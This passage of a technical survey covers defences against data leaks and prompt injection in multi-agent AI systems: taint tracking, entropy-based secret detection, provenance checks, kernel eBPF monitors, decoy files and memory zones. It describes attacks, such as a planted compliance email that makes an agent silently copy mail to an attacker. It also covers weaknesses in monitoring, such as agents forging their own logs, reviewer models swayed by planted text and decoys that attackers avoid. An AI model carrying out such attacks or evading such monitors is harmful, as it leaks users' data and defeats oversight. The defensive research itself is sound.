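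| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Data passed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Source and sink both used, with no flow between them | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Output the model could have written from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

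The 30 cross-session and cross-agent scenarios are the closest to a leak through a shared store. NeuroTaint detected 28 of them, and the baseline detected five. NeuroTaint's saved labels probably account for much of that gap. With so few scenarios, NeuroTaint's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%.

NeuroTaint had its lowest recall on Mem0, a memory service that several agents might share. It found seven of the ten real flows there. The stricter similarity threshold for retrieved text may have contributed, because it requires a closer match when data comes out of a store. Ten scenarios are too few to be sure that Mem0 is harder than the other frameworks.

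The comparison with FIDES is weaker evidence than it seems. Tossing a coin for each scenario would give a precision and recall of about 0.5, so the baseline did barely better than chance. It flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests it may not have worked properly there. The baseline also treated any path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of a flow. FIDES itself is designed to block forbidden calls, and TaintBench doesn't measure how well it does that. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

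There are also reasons to treat NeuroTaint's own scores with caution:

- The researchers who designed the detector also designed the benchmark. They fixed the labels before comparing the two systems, which helps, but both may reflect the same ideas about what a flow looks like.
- The scenarios come from a common set of templates adapted to each framework, so there are far fewer than 400 independent cases.
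- Cai and colleagues raised the threshold for shared meaning to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If this refers to the harmless scenarios, the detector used a setting that depended on the right answer, which would have reduced its false alarms.

Recall also depends on the model that runs the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model stopping some attacks before the data reached a sink. The benchmark labels each scenario by what it was designed to do, so it still counts the stopped attacks as real flows, and recall can fall because the agent behaved better.

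### When two texts are about the same thing

NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms, including one in each of the 14 scenarios where the output was on the same topic as the source. An embedding can show that two texts have similar meanings, but not that one came from the other.

This is a serious weakness for a team of agents, because agents working on the same job usually write about the same subject. Suppose an engineer issues a public bulletin saying that a server on Mill Lane failed at nine. An update that the publishing agent bases entirely on the bulletin will still resemble the confidential notes about the outage.

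The precision of 0.921 therefore depends on how rare such cases are in TaintBench, where they make up 14 of the 200 harmless scenarios. If they made up 100 and nothing else changed, NeuroTaint would raise about 101 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 187/288, or about 0.65.

Details that appear only in the confidential source would be better evidence than a shared topic. If the update gives an account number that was in the notes but not in the bulletin, the number probably came from the notes.

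### A second model reviews the alarms

Cai and colleagues also had a second model review all 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged. They gave the second model the source text, the content of the outgoing call, NeuroTaint's evidence and a short record of the run, and used it to judge whether the action was unsafe and should be blocked.

| Reviewer | Real flows still flagged, of 200 | False alarms remaining |
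|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 126 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 |

The choice of reviewer matters a great deal. The best reviewer dismissed every false alarm and only eight real flows, while the weakest dismissed 61 real flows, nearly a third of those it reviewed.

These results are probably too optimistic. The reviewer's instructions included a warning that some flagged cases would be harmless, with "topical-overlap" as an example. The benchmark uses the same name for the group that caused most of the false alarms. For each case, the reviewer also received the scenario's identifier and the type of flow. A reviewer in a real company would have none of these hints.

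The reviewer also judged whether an action looked unsafe, without an operator's policy stating who may receive what. To judge whether a flow of confidential data is authorised, it would need to know the recipient and that policy. Because the reviewer reads the source text, an attacker could plant instructions there to influence its verdict.

### From untrusted text to secrets

NeuroTaint was built to detect whether an attacker's text reached a sink. Its sources are mostly web searches, retrieved documents, browsers and memory, although a few are internal files and knowledge bases. An operator who wants to protect secrets could instead list the customer database as a source. The graph and the comparisons would work the same way, since neither depends on why the operator chose a source.

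However, NeuroTaint's scores might not carry over to confidential data. An attacker's instruction usually has a distinctive meaning that an embedding can capture, but a secret may be a single number, name or date in an ordinary sentence. Two sentences that differ only in a number tend to have very similar embeddings, so the detector could flag a harmless sentence. It could also miss a sentence that reveals the number in an unrelated context. Until someone tests NeuroTaint on confidential sources, its 93.5% recall is only indirect evidence of how many leaks it would find.

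Nor do the scores cover deliberately hidden encodings, which Cai and colleagues leave out of scope.

NeuroTaint can't stop a leak because its audit happens after the data has gone. The audit takes only about a quarter of a second per run and doesn't slow the agent down. It can identify which source leaked, through which memory entry and into which call. An operator needs this information to replace a password or notify customers.

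### Looking for secrets as the model writes

*PRISM* (May 2026) describes a system that acts earlier. It monitors each agent separately and checks text as the model generates it, before the text enters the agents' shared context. It is designed for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

PRISM relies mainly on a change in how a model chooses its words. A model gives every possible next token a probability. In ordinary writing, several tokens are often plausible, but when a model copies an access key, it is nearly certain of each one. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If *P*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the entropy is:

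*H* = −Σ *P*(*v*) log *P*(*v*)

It is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely. PRISM combines low entropy with other signals, such as whether the text has the format of a key, into a feature list **f**. It then calculates a risk score between 0 and 1:

*r* = σ(**w** · **f** + *b*)

Here **w** contains the weight of each signal, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. PRISM lets a token pass if its score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is from 0.30 up to 0.60, and stops the model from writing further if the score is 0.60 or higher.

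*PRISM* proves that a model can't copy a string reliably without its entropy falling. But low entropy doesn't always mean copying, because a model is also nearly certain when it writes a standard phrase or a familiar line of code. In the training tasks, entropy as a share of its maximum averaged 0.094 for outputs with a leak and 0.183 for clean ones, but both groups had a standard deviation of 0.14, so they overlapped heavily. This overlap is presumably why the format of the text received the largest weight.

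In the main test, a team of four agents running small open models performed 2,000 invented tasks in a simulated company. At least one secret appeared in 71.2% of the final outputs without a defence and in none with PRISM. The best alternative, a trained model that marks sensitive passages in finished text, let secrets through in 15.0% of tasks. PRISM added about 5.5 milliseconds per task.

Some of the other reported figures can't all be right:

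- The paper says that PRISM left 89.3% of outputs unchanged. But 71.2% of outputs contained a secret without it, so removing every secret should have meant changing far more than 10.7%.
- It reports no false alarms, yet 30.8% of the clean tasks had risk scores of 0.65 to 0.75, which is high enough for PRISM to stop the model.
- It gives a recall of 0.712 alongside a leak rate of zero, and defines recall differently in two places. The recall is also identical to the share of tasks that leaked without a defence, which may point to a mistake in the calculation.

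The result of zero leaks could still be correct, but the paper doesn't establish how much harmless work PRISM would interrupt.

In a smaller analysis, PRISM intervened first at the planning agent in 18 of 25 cases, although no secret had reached that agent. The paper presents this as early warning. It might equally mean that PRISM learned to recognise suspicious requests, in which case it could miss a careless leak that starts with an ordinary request.

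PRISM's main advantage for a shared store is that it can stop a secret before any other agent reads it. But it can't recognise a diagnosis or a description of three customers, and the paper leaves paraphrased secrets to future work. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial model services don't provide. In a separate test of 200 tasks, a version that uses only the text let secrets through in 1.4% of cases.

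### Checking where each argument came from

A system can also have the agent's own model record where it got each piece of information. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds two fields to every tool for this purpose. Whenever the model calls a tool, it must use them to record where each argument came from, such as the user's request or an earlier tool result, and whether it copied the value, derived it from something else or made it up. The software removes these fields before the tool runs.

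Agent-Sentry turns the answers into a provenance graph and learns from earlier runs which patterns are normal. It then checks each action before it happens, in up to three stages:

1. A classifier examines the pattern of calls and sources. One version is a set of decision trees trained on 17 features, including the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. It estimates the probability that the action is malicious, allows it below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66. Another version uses hand-written detectors combined into rules.
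2. If the classifier is unsure, the software looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are on the list and come from sources it can verify.
3. If there is still doubt, a separate model compares the action with the user's request and short extracts from the untrusted sources.

Tracing where a value came from can help distinguish an attack from legitimate work when both use the same value. In one of the test settings, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others, so a list of approved addresses must either let the attack through or block legitimate emails. In the attack cases, Agent-Sentry can detect that the address came from an untrusted document and that the user never asked to email anyone.

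The paper's headline figures are 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of ordinary runs allowed, but the researchers fitted the rules to the same runs they tested them on. The table also gives results on runs the system had not seen. The table covers AgentDojo, AgentDyn (a benchmark with more open-ended tasks) and a larger benchmark the researchers built.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Rules: attacks blocked, ordinary runs allowed | Decision trees: attacks blocked, ordinary runs allowed |
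|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | 94.3%, 95.1% | Not reported |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2%, 87.1% | 91.2%, 69.1% |
| The researchers' benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 95.0%, 79.1% | 90.9%, 64.4% |
| The researchers' benchmark | Other runs from the same benchmark | 95.3%, 89.3% | 96.8%, 96.4% |

Agent-Sentry blocked over 90% of attacks in every test, but the share of ordinary work it allowed varied widely. Its decision trees did best with thousands of similar runs to learn from, and blocked about a third of ordinary runs when the tasks were unfamiliar. An operator who gives a team of agents a new kind of job can therefore expect many false alarms at first.

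Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the model's account of its sources isn't always reliable, especially if an attacker has influenced the model. The software checks some of these claims against the text of earlier tool results. For example, it can detect that a value attributed to the user's request appears word for word in an untrusted email. This check works on copied values, but if the model rewrites a passage and names the wrong source, the software has little to compare.

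Agent-Sentry also follows only one agent's run. The publishing agent can truthfully report that its text came from notes.txt, but its graph doesn't show that the records agent took the text from the customer database. The system aims to block actions the user didn't ask for, but the user in the outage example wanted an update posted, so it might not block the post.

### The three systems and the outage team

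Nobody has tested NeuroTaint, PRISM and Agent-Sentry on the same set of leaks between agents, so the table gives the likely result for four events based on how each system works. It assumes that the operator has listed the customer database as a NeuroTaint source and that both agents feed the same graph.

| Event | NeuroTaint | PRISM | Agent-Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records agent copies an access key into notes.txt | Flags it afterwards, if the key's file is a source and writing files counts as a sink | Designed to stop it before the key is saved | Probably allows it |
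| The publishing agent posts customers' names and email addresses | Probably flags it afterwards | Might react to the format of the addresses | Probably allows it, because the user asked for an update |
| The publishing agent describes the customers without naming them | May flag it afterwards, by meaning | Misses it | Probably allows it |
| Text planted in an email makes the publishing agent send notes.txt to a stranger | Probably flags it afterwards | Misses it unless the file contains credentials | Designed to block it |

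Only NeuroTaint addresses the careless leak in the original example, and it does so after the post has gone out. An operator could instead run its comparisons before each post, since the first four are quick, but a false alarm would then delay an update as well as adding to a reviewer's queue.

It would be risky to counter label creep by lowering a blocked post's label and releasing it whenever NeuroTaint's comparisons find no trace of customer data, because the data may have changed too much to recognise. On TaintBench, NeuroTaint missed 7 of the 42 flows in which models had reworded the text over several steps. A match is still a good reason to investigate a post.

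## What do operating-system and network records add?

Operating-system records can show that a program read a shared file even when the read is missing from the agent's log, and network records can show that something then left the system. These records supplement tracing tools like NeuroTaint, which can only connect reads and writes that appear in the agent's log.

### What an agent's own log leaves out

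An agent framework logs the events it handles itself, such as prompts, replies and tool calls. *AgentTracer* (2026) points out that code launched by a tool call can change files or contact the network without making a separate tool call for each action. Investigators can recover those actions from system records if they can link those records to the original call.

The log can also end too early. A background program that checks a folder every minute may pick up an agent's file after the agent has finished, and the agent's log will have no record of it.

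A third problem is that the agent may be able to change the log. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared coding agents with operating systems and found that an agent writes its own audit log in files that its tools can modify. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and all three accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user. Operating-system records are harder for an agent to forge if it doesn't have administrator rights.

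### Agent-Warden

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that follows files from one process (a running program) to another on Linux. It relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out file reads and writes for every process. A feature called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel first checks each program and rejects any it can't verify as safe.

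Agent-Warden marks the agent's process and passes the mark on by four rules:

1. A process that a marked process starts gets the mark.
2. A file that a marked process writes gets the mark.
3. A process that reads a marked file gets the mark.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it gets the mark.

The second and third rules work like those of Hegelich and colleagues' workspace ledger, but they apply to any program on the machine. The mark is attached to the file's inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it. Agent-Warden also sends each event to a separate program, which builds a provenance graph.

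In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script then read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records what happens inside an agent application, had no record of the second script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, but these were repeats of one scenario, so they are better evidence that it works consistently than that it would work in other scenarios.

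Cui and colleagues also report a delayed read. About 77 seconds into a test, a background service tried to read a file the agent had left behind. The agent's main work had ended tens of seconds earlier, but the file was still marked.

That is a short delay compared with the weeks that notes.txt might sit in a workspace. Linux keeps the inodes of recently used files in memory. When it drops an inode to free space, or when the machine restarts, Agent-Warden's mark disappears while the file stays on disk. Cui and colleagues suggest saving the mark on disk with the file, but they haven't built this. For now, Agent-Warden is least reliable over long delays, which are also the hardest to trace by other means.

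Agent-Warden slowed a demanding test of process and file operations by 0.2% to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, and the rules could spread marks widely. For example, a backup program that reads one marked file gets the mark and passes it to every file it writes afterward. Agent-Warden also doesn't track network connections, so its graph wouldn't include the publishing agent's post.

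### Cutting off the network after a read

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a second system from much the same team, covers the network step and can also block it. A person assigns each listed file one of three rules: allow, deny or no egress. A process may read a no-egress file and keep working, but the kernel then stops it from sending data over the network, even through a connection it opened before the read.

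One of the 19 security tests closely matches the outage example. A restricted process writes a file, a second process reads it, and the second process then can't use the network. ContractWarden passed all 19 tests in each of the 30 repetitions.

For programs that constantly open and read files, the checks caused a slowdown of 12% to 13% in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. The physical machine is faster, so the extra work takes up a larger share of the time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down much less.

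ContractWarden doesn't inspect what a process sends, so, like the label rules, it would block even a harmless message reporting a server failure. The task can't lift the restriction itself, so the operator would need a separate release step to avoid label creep.

### Linking a system event to the model's instructions

A kernel record can show that a process wrote a file, but not what the user asked for or what the model replied. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, also used eBPF to capture the messages between an agent and its model, by reading them just before encryption and just after decryption. AgentSight links a message to a system event in three ways:

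- The agent's process, or one that it started, caused the event.
- The event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply.
- A file name, command or web address in the reply also appears in the event.

This works well for immediate actions. In one test, a deceptive webpage caused an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model identified the attack from those 37. Monitoring increased running time by 2.9% on average.

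An action taken an hour later falls outside the time window, and an unrelated process may carry it out. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by numbering each new request to the model. The kernel then attaches that number to the processes, files and connections that follow from the request. Suppose the records agent writes notes.txt while working on request 41, and the publishing agent opens it during request 58. AgentLoupe would record a link between the two requests but keep their events separate, so that later actions don't all end up in one huge chain.

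AgentLoupe traced a malicious scheduled job back to the request that created it, even though the job ran after a delay and outside the agent's processes. In a second test, it linked a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had saved in a file. AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how many links it misses or wrongly adds. They conclude from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would miss both cases, but leave a side-by-side comparison to future work.

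### The cross-layer semantic graph

*Beyond Input Guardrails* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines agents' messages with system records in one graph and uses a model to look for attacks in it. Its system, MAScope, stores each event as five items: the layer (agent or kernel), the actor, the action, the target and the time. In the graph, an agent can call another agent or start a process, and a process can read a file or send data to a network address. MAScope aligns the times in the two sets of records and converts names to a common form so that it can link an agent's tool call to the resulting process.

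It then looks for suspicious paths in three steps:

1. A model finds sensitive items in the records, such as passwords and email addresses, and each item gets a score from 0 to 1 based on its type and context.
2. MAScope scores each event by the sensitive items in it, the kind of action, and whether the destination is on a trusted list. A path's score is the sum of its events' scores, with older events counting for less.
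3. A second model reviews the highest-scoring paths. It checks whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, whether an agent exceeded its privileges, and whether the actions fit a summary of the user's intentions.

The discount for older events could hide a delayed leak. If an event lost 1% of its weight every hour, a read one week before the post would keep 0.99¹⁶⁸, or about 18%, of its weight. An operator worried about slow leaks could turn the discount off.

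The test data came from ten simulated attacks on multi-agent systems built with LangGraph, including a recruitment service, an email system and a coding assistant. Wei and colleagues hand-labelled the attack steps and paths in 14,927 records. Their baseline used the same model (GPT-5.2) and security rules, but it received the raw logs without the graph.

| Measure | MAScope | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
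| Malicious steps found, of 72 | 55 | 15 |
| Harmless steps wrongly flagged | 2 | 50 |
| Complete attack paths found, of 23 | 13 | Not reported |
| Paths wrongly flagged | 3 | Not reported |

Joining the events clearly helped. In one attack, a planted email led one agent to look up staff addresses and another to send emails to them. The baseline evaluated the lookup and the emails separately and classified both as routine, while MAScope flagged the path that connected them. Of the baseline's 50 false alarms, 38 came from a single scenario, so the total is less representative than it looks. MAScope's count of three wrongly flagged paths may be too low, because its results for the individual scenarios add up to four.

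All ten scenarios contained an attack, so these results don't show how often MAScope would flag ordinary work.

The system could also miss the careless leak in the outage example. In a later version of the paper, which renames the system AScope, an item counts as sensitive if it scores at least 0.7. The average starting score is 0.96 for passwords but 0.68 for contact details, so customers' email addresses would fall just below the threshold unless the context raised their score.

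### The outage in three sets of records

Suppose the records agent saves its notes with an ordinary file tool, and the publishing agent opens them through a script. The operator has three records: the framework's log, a kernel record that covers files and connections, and an egress log, which is a firewall or proxy's list of outbound connections.

| Event | Framework log | Kernel record | Egress log |
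|---|---|---|---|
| The records agent queries the customer database | The query and its result | A process exchanged data with the database | Nothing, if the database is internal |
| The records agent writes notes.txt | The tool call and the text | The same process wrote the file | Nothing |
| The publishing agent runs a script that opens notes.txt | The command, and perhaps the script's output | A second process started a script, which read the file | Nothing |
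| The publishing agent posts the update | The tool call and the text of the post | The second process connected to an outside address and sent data | The time, destination and amount of data, but usually not the text, because of encryption |

The kernel record shows the missing read, and the framework log contains the text and the reason for each action. The egress log is a check on both, because it should still list the connection even if monitoring on the agents' machine failed.

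The records don't join up by themselves. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) says that the software must pass stable identifiers into tool processes and their logs. The outage team would need these:

| Link | Identifier that both records need |
|---|---|
| Agent's tool call to process | A tool-call number that the process receives when it starts |
| One process event to another | The process number and start time, because Linux reuses process numbers |
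| File write to later read | The disk and inode number, because a file's name can change |
| Kernel record to egress log | The addresses and ports at both ends, and the time |

The clocks that timestamp the records also have to agree. If a whole team of agents runs inside one process, as it can in LangGraph, the process ID doesn't show which agent acted, so each event needs the agent's name or request ID too.

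### Memory services and agents on other machines

If the agents share a hosted memory service instead of notes.txt, the kernel on their machine records only encrypted traffic to the service, which can't show that one agent saved an entry and another retrieved it. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) describes a log that records the key of each memory entry at every write and read, so a simple lookup matches reads to writes. A vector memory would need to log the identifier of every entry a search returned, because the query alone doesn't show what the agent received.

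An agent on another company's computer creates a similar gap. The operator's records end when the message leaves, and the kernel's marks aren't sent with it. The message can include a job number for the other company to log, but the operator then has to rely on that company's records.

### Decoy files

A decoy file can reveal unexpected access without a complete graph. The operator puts a file that no task needs, such as a fake password list, in the shared workspace and sets the operating system to raise an alert when any process opens it. *PHANTOM* (2026) calls such decoys honeytokens and treats any access as an "unambiguous policy violation", because the decoy has no legitimate use.

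That reasoning suits a human intruder better than an agent. An agent looking for the cause of an outage may open every file in the folder, and a backup program will. The alert proves only that a particular process opened the decoy at a particular time, not that the process read any real secrets, that anything left the system, or that someone had planted instructions.

A fake access key can provide stronger evidence. If someone tries the key from an outside address, the key must have left the system, even if nobody noticed at the time. Putting a different key in each store would also show which store it came from. An alert on opening a file works even when a model's rewriting would remove a canary from the text.

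An untouched decoy is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. In the original outage example, the publishing agent opens only notes.txt, so a decoy beside it wouldn't raise an alert. An attacker may also recognise the decoy and avoid it. *PHANTOM* warns that keys made from a generic template often don't resemble an organisation's real ones.

### A read followed by a send

The main limit of system records is that they show a process reading a file and then sending data, but not whether the data came from the file. Suppose the publishing agent opens notes.txt before each of two posts. In the first post it writes only that a server has failed, and in the second it describes the affected customers. In both cases, the kernel records that a process read the file, connected to the status page's host and sent a few hundred bytes.

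In ordinary programs, security researchers can track data more finely, even through individual processor instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that such tracking doesn't yet work through a language model. The model also often runs on another company's servers, where the operator's kernel can't monitor it.

The records can still rule out some explanations. If the publishing agent first read notes.txt after it sent the post, that read can't explain the post's contents. The amount of data sent can also help. A 300-byte post can't hold a customer list of several megabytes, though it can easily hold one patient's name and diagnosis.

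To tell the two posts apart, an investigator has to compare their text with the notes as they were when the agent read them. The kernel record identifies the file the agent read and when, but another agent may have overwritten that file since, so the operator also needs to keep earlier versions of shared files.

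## How should an operator place the checks and handle the alerts?

An operator should first remove every connection between agents that no task needs. On the paths that remain, it usually makes sense to track data at each write and read, and to block forbidden data when an agent tries to send it out. Removing paths early also reduces alerts, which matters because forbidden calls are probably rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones by more than a hundred to one.

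### The audit before deployment

The audit uses the graph of sources, agents, stores and sinks, and has four steps:

1. List every sensitive source, untrusted source, shared store and sink. Work from the permissions the agents actually have, because design documents can miss stores like the package repository that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.
2. Search the graph from each sensitive source to find every sink its data could reach.
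3. For each connection on those paths, name the task that needs it. If nobody can, remove the connection.
4. Search again, and write a rule for each remaining path that states which data may travel along it, to whom and for what purpose.

The table applies the third step to the outage team, including the support agent that reads incoming email.

| Connection | Does a task need it? | Change |
|---|---|---|
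| Records agent reads customers' names and email addresses | No, it only has to report how many accounts lost service | Replace its database access with a query that returns the number |
| Records agent writes to notes.txt | Yes | None |
| Support agent writes to notes.txt | No, only staff use its summaries | Give it a separate file that the other agents can't read |
| Publishing agent reads notes.txt | Yes | None |
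| Publishing agent can contact any website | No, it only posts to the status page | Allow only that address |

After these changes, the status page can still receive the number of affected accounts but not the names. The operator no longer needs a detector that recognises names in the notes, and text from an email can't reach the other two agents through the file.

The operator has to repeat the audit after adding a tool or an agent. This would be impractical when agents start other agents, but a rule in Hegelich and colleagues' system helps. An agent can give a new agent only permissions it already has, and can narrow them but not widen them. Any path through the new agent then already exists through its parent, so the audit still holds unless the new agent also gets another way to exchange messages.

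### Memory zones in ZoneClaw

Some stores mix information that agents should act on with claims they should keep only for reference. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for assistants like OpenClaw, which reload their memory files at the start of every session and give everything in them equal weight.

In one attack, the attacker sends an email disguised as a notice from the IT department. The email says that a compliance archive must receive a copy of all outgoing mail, and the agent saves this as a fact. When the user asks the agent to email a colleague in a later session, the agent adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. The colleague receives the right message, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

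ZoneClaw divides the memory into three zones:

| Zone | Contents | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The user's rules | No agent |
| Trusted | Facts and procedures that agents may act on | The gatekeeper |
| Untrusted | Claims from emails, webpages and chats, with their sources | The observer |

It also divides the assistant into four roles. The observer reads outside content but can't take outside actions. The planner breaks up the user's request and the executor carries it out, and neither can see the untrusted zone. The gatekeeper decides which claims to move into the trusted zone by checking them against the policy and existing trusted memory. An attacker can't write directly to the policy or trusted memory, so false evidence of approval in the same email shouldn't help. No attack succeeded in 15 trials of that tactic or in 15 others where the attacker split the instruction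 between two emails.

The gatekeeper is still a language model making a judgment. In another test, it moved three harmless new facts into the trusted zone in all 30 trials, even though trusted memory presumably held nothing to confirm a new travel code. Its decisions seem to depend largely on whether a claim would change what the agent does.

Ma and colleagues ran four attacks in two settings with four models, 480 trials in total. Attacks succeeded in 372 trials without a defence and in 6 with ZoneClaw. All six involved the model Qwen3.7-Plus. With ZoneClaw, the agent completed the user's task in 458 trials.

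ZoneClaw's effect on usefulness is less clear. On 30 ordinary tasks with no attack, the average score was 47.0% with ZoneClaw and 50.6% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 10.7 percentage points to a gain of 2.2, so the test was too small to show whether ZoneClaw made the agent less useful. In one scenario, the agent took 2.26 times as long with ZoneClaw, and the model's usage charges were 1.74 times as high. In another trial, the user told the agent to post an update without further approval, but the executor didn't have access to that part of the conversation and refused to post.

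ZoneClaw was built to stop poisoned memory rather than leaks. Two of its four attacks end with an outgoing message copied to the wrong place, but the zones record whether a claim is trustworthy, not whether it is confidential. Customer details from the company's own database would count as trustworthy, so the executor could read them and send them out.

Protecting secrets requires a restriction in the opposite direction. The operator could keep confidential entries in a zone that agents can't read if they can send data outside the system, and let a gatekeeper declassify only specific facts. Nobody has tested ZoneClaw with such a zone. The prototype enforces its zones through each role's context and tool settings, but in a production system the storage service would need to enforce them.

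### Checks at write, read and egress

Software can check data when an agent writes it to a store, when another agent reads it, and when an agent tries to send it out.

| Check | What the software can know | What a mistaken block costs | What it can prevent that a later check can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The writer, the text and what the writer has read, but not who will read the entry | Other agents lose information they may need | Copies in the store, its backups and other agents' contexts |
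| Read | The reader, its task and the entry's label, but not what the reader will do with the data | The reader may finish the job with a gap in its information | Data influencing the reader's later choices without appearing in them |
| Egress | The recipient, the outgoing text and the history of labels | The job stops at its last step | Nothing comes later, and the operator can't recall data once it has gone |

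Ma and colleagues' tests show how checks at different points fail. They adapted a defence called Watcher, in which a second model reviews each proposed change to memory. In one trial, Watcher approved the false rule about the compliance archive and described the attacker's address as "a functional mailbox address, not a secret". Watcher was correct that saving the rule disclosed nothing, but the leak happened in the next session, when the agent followed the rule.

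Another defence, ClawGuard, checks each tool call against limits based on the current task. The table compares the two defences on the archive attack and on a similar attack in which a chat post tells the agent to copy status updates to a second channel. All these trials used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Defence | Archive attack succeeded | Chat attack succeeded | Requested email sent correctly during the archive attack |
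|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Watcher | 8 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| ClawGuard | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

ClawGuard stopped every email to the outside address but did nothing to stop the chat attack, probably because the chat channel looked like an ordinary internal one. It also interfered with legitimate email. An egress check therefore needs an explicit list of who may receive what, because it can't rely on whether something looks suspicious.

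A sensible default is to update labels at every read and write, and to block at egress, as Hegelich and colleagues' ledger does. This lets the agents keep working for as long as possible, and the software decides whether to block once the recipient is known.

Software should block earlier in two cases. It should stop agents from writing passwords and access keys to shared notes, because these have recognisable formats and agents rarely have a good reason to put them there. It should also treat a write to any store that outsiders can read as an egress call. When an agent reads from shared memory, the software can leave out entries that the agent's task doesn't require, which also slows label creep.

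### How many alerts to expect

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 outbound calls a day and 5 of them are forbidden. A detector with NeuroTaint's recall of 0.935 would catch about 4.7 of them (5 × 0.935). The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector flags the other 9,995 calls.

On Cai and colleagues' TaintBench, NeuroTaint flagged 16 of the 200 harmless scenarios, or 8%. Fifteen of those false alarms came from the 20 scenarios in which the output was on the same topic as the source or could have come from the model's general knowledge. It flagged only one of the other 180.

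| Share of permitted calls flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (16 in 200) | About 800 | 0.6% |
| 0.56% (1 in 180) | About 56 | 8% |
| 0.047% (about 1 in 2,100) | About 5 | 50% |

If each alert takes five minutes to review, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 67 hours in the first row and about five in the second. At the rate in the last row, half the alerts would be real.

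Neither TaintBench rate can be assumed in the field, for several reasons:

- A real team could have many more cases in which the output and the source share a topic.
- A real call happens once, so there is no majority vote over five runs to smooth out chance errors.
- One false alarm in 180 is too few to give a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 3.1%, or from 1 to about 300 false alarms a day.
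- The rates may not carry over from attackers' text to confidential records.

A second model can review the alerts. The best reviewer raised no false alarms on the 200 harmless scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.8%, or about 180 false alarms a day.

Checking fewer calls may help more. Suppose the audit shows that only 500 of the 10,000 daily calls come from agents that can receive data from a sensitive source. If the graph is complete, all 5 forbidden calls are among them. At the 8% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms a day instead of 800 and still catch as many leaks.

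The operator can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector for a few weeks without letting it block anything. Nearly all calls are legitimate, so the share of calls it flags will be close to the false-alarm rate. To measure how many leaks the detector misses, the operator needs to plant test data.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do.

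| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the call | The recipient is outside the company and the data may be confidential | Delays legitimate work |
| Redact the data | The software can identify the exact value, such as an access key | Misses reworded facts and can remove something the recipient needs |
| Ask a person | The rule depends on context that the software lacks | People stop reading the requests if there are too many |
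| Revoke the agent's access | There is strong evidence that an attacker controls the agent or that it is evading its rules | Stops all of the agent's work and doesn't remove copies already made |
| Log only | The evidence is weak, or the operator is still measuring the detector | Doesn't stop the leak |

Revoking access is a drastic response to weak evidence. If an agent touches a decoy file in Hegelich and colleagues' system, even to check the file's details, the system revokes access for that agent and every other agent whose permissions come from the same original grant. This could contain an attack quickly, but it could also shut down the outage team because one agent innocently searched the folder.

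Asking people to approve requests can create approval fatigue, where they approve without reading properly. With 800 false alarms and fewer than five real ones, a reviewer who approved everything would be right more than 99% of the time and would have little reason to look closely. Hegelich and colleagues argue that unexplained error codes make this worse, because people learn to bypass the checks. Their system explains the danger in plain language and decodes disguised commands before it asks for approval. They tested the automated checks, but not whether the explanations help people make better decisions.

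The explanation a reviewer sees should come from system records, not from the agent requesting approval. OWASP (2025), the software security organisation, lists misplaced human trust among its top ten risks for agent applications because confident, polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions. The operator can also reserve human review for a few serious kinds of release, such as sending customer data to a new recipient, and have software decide the rest by fixed rules.

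### What an alert should contain

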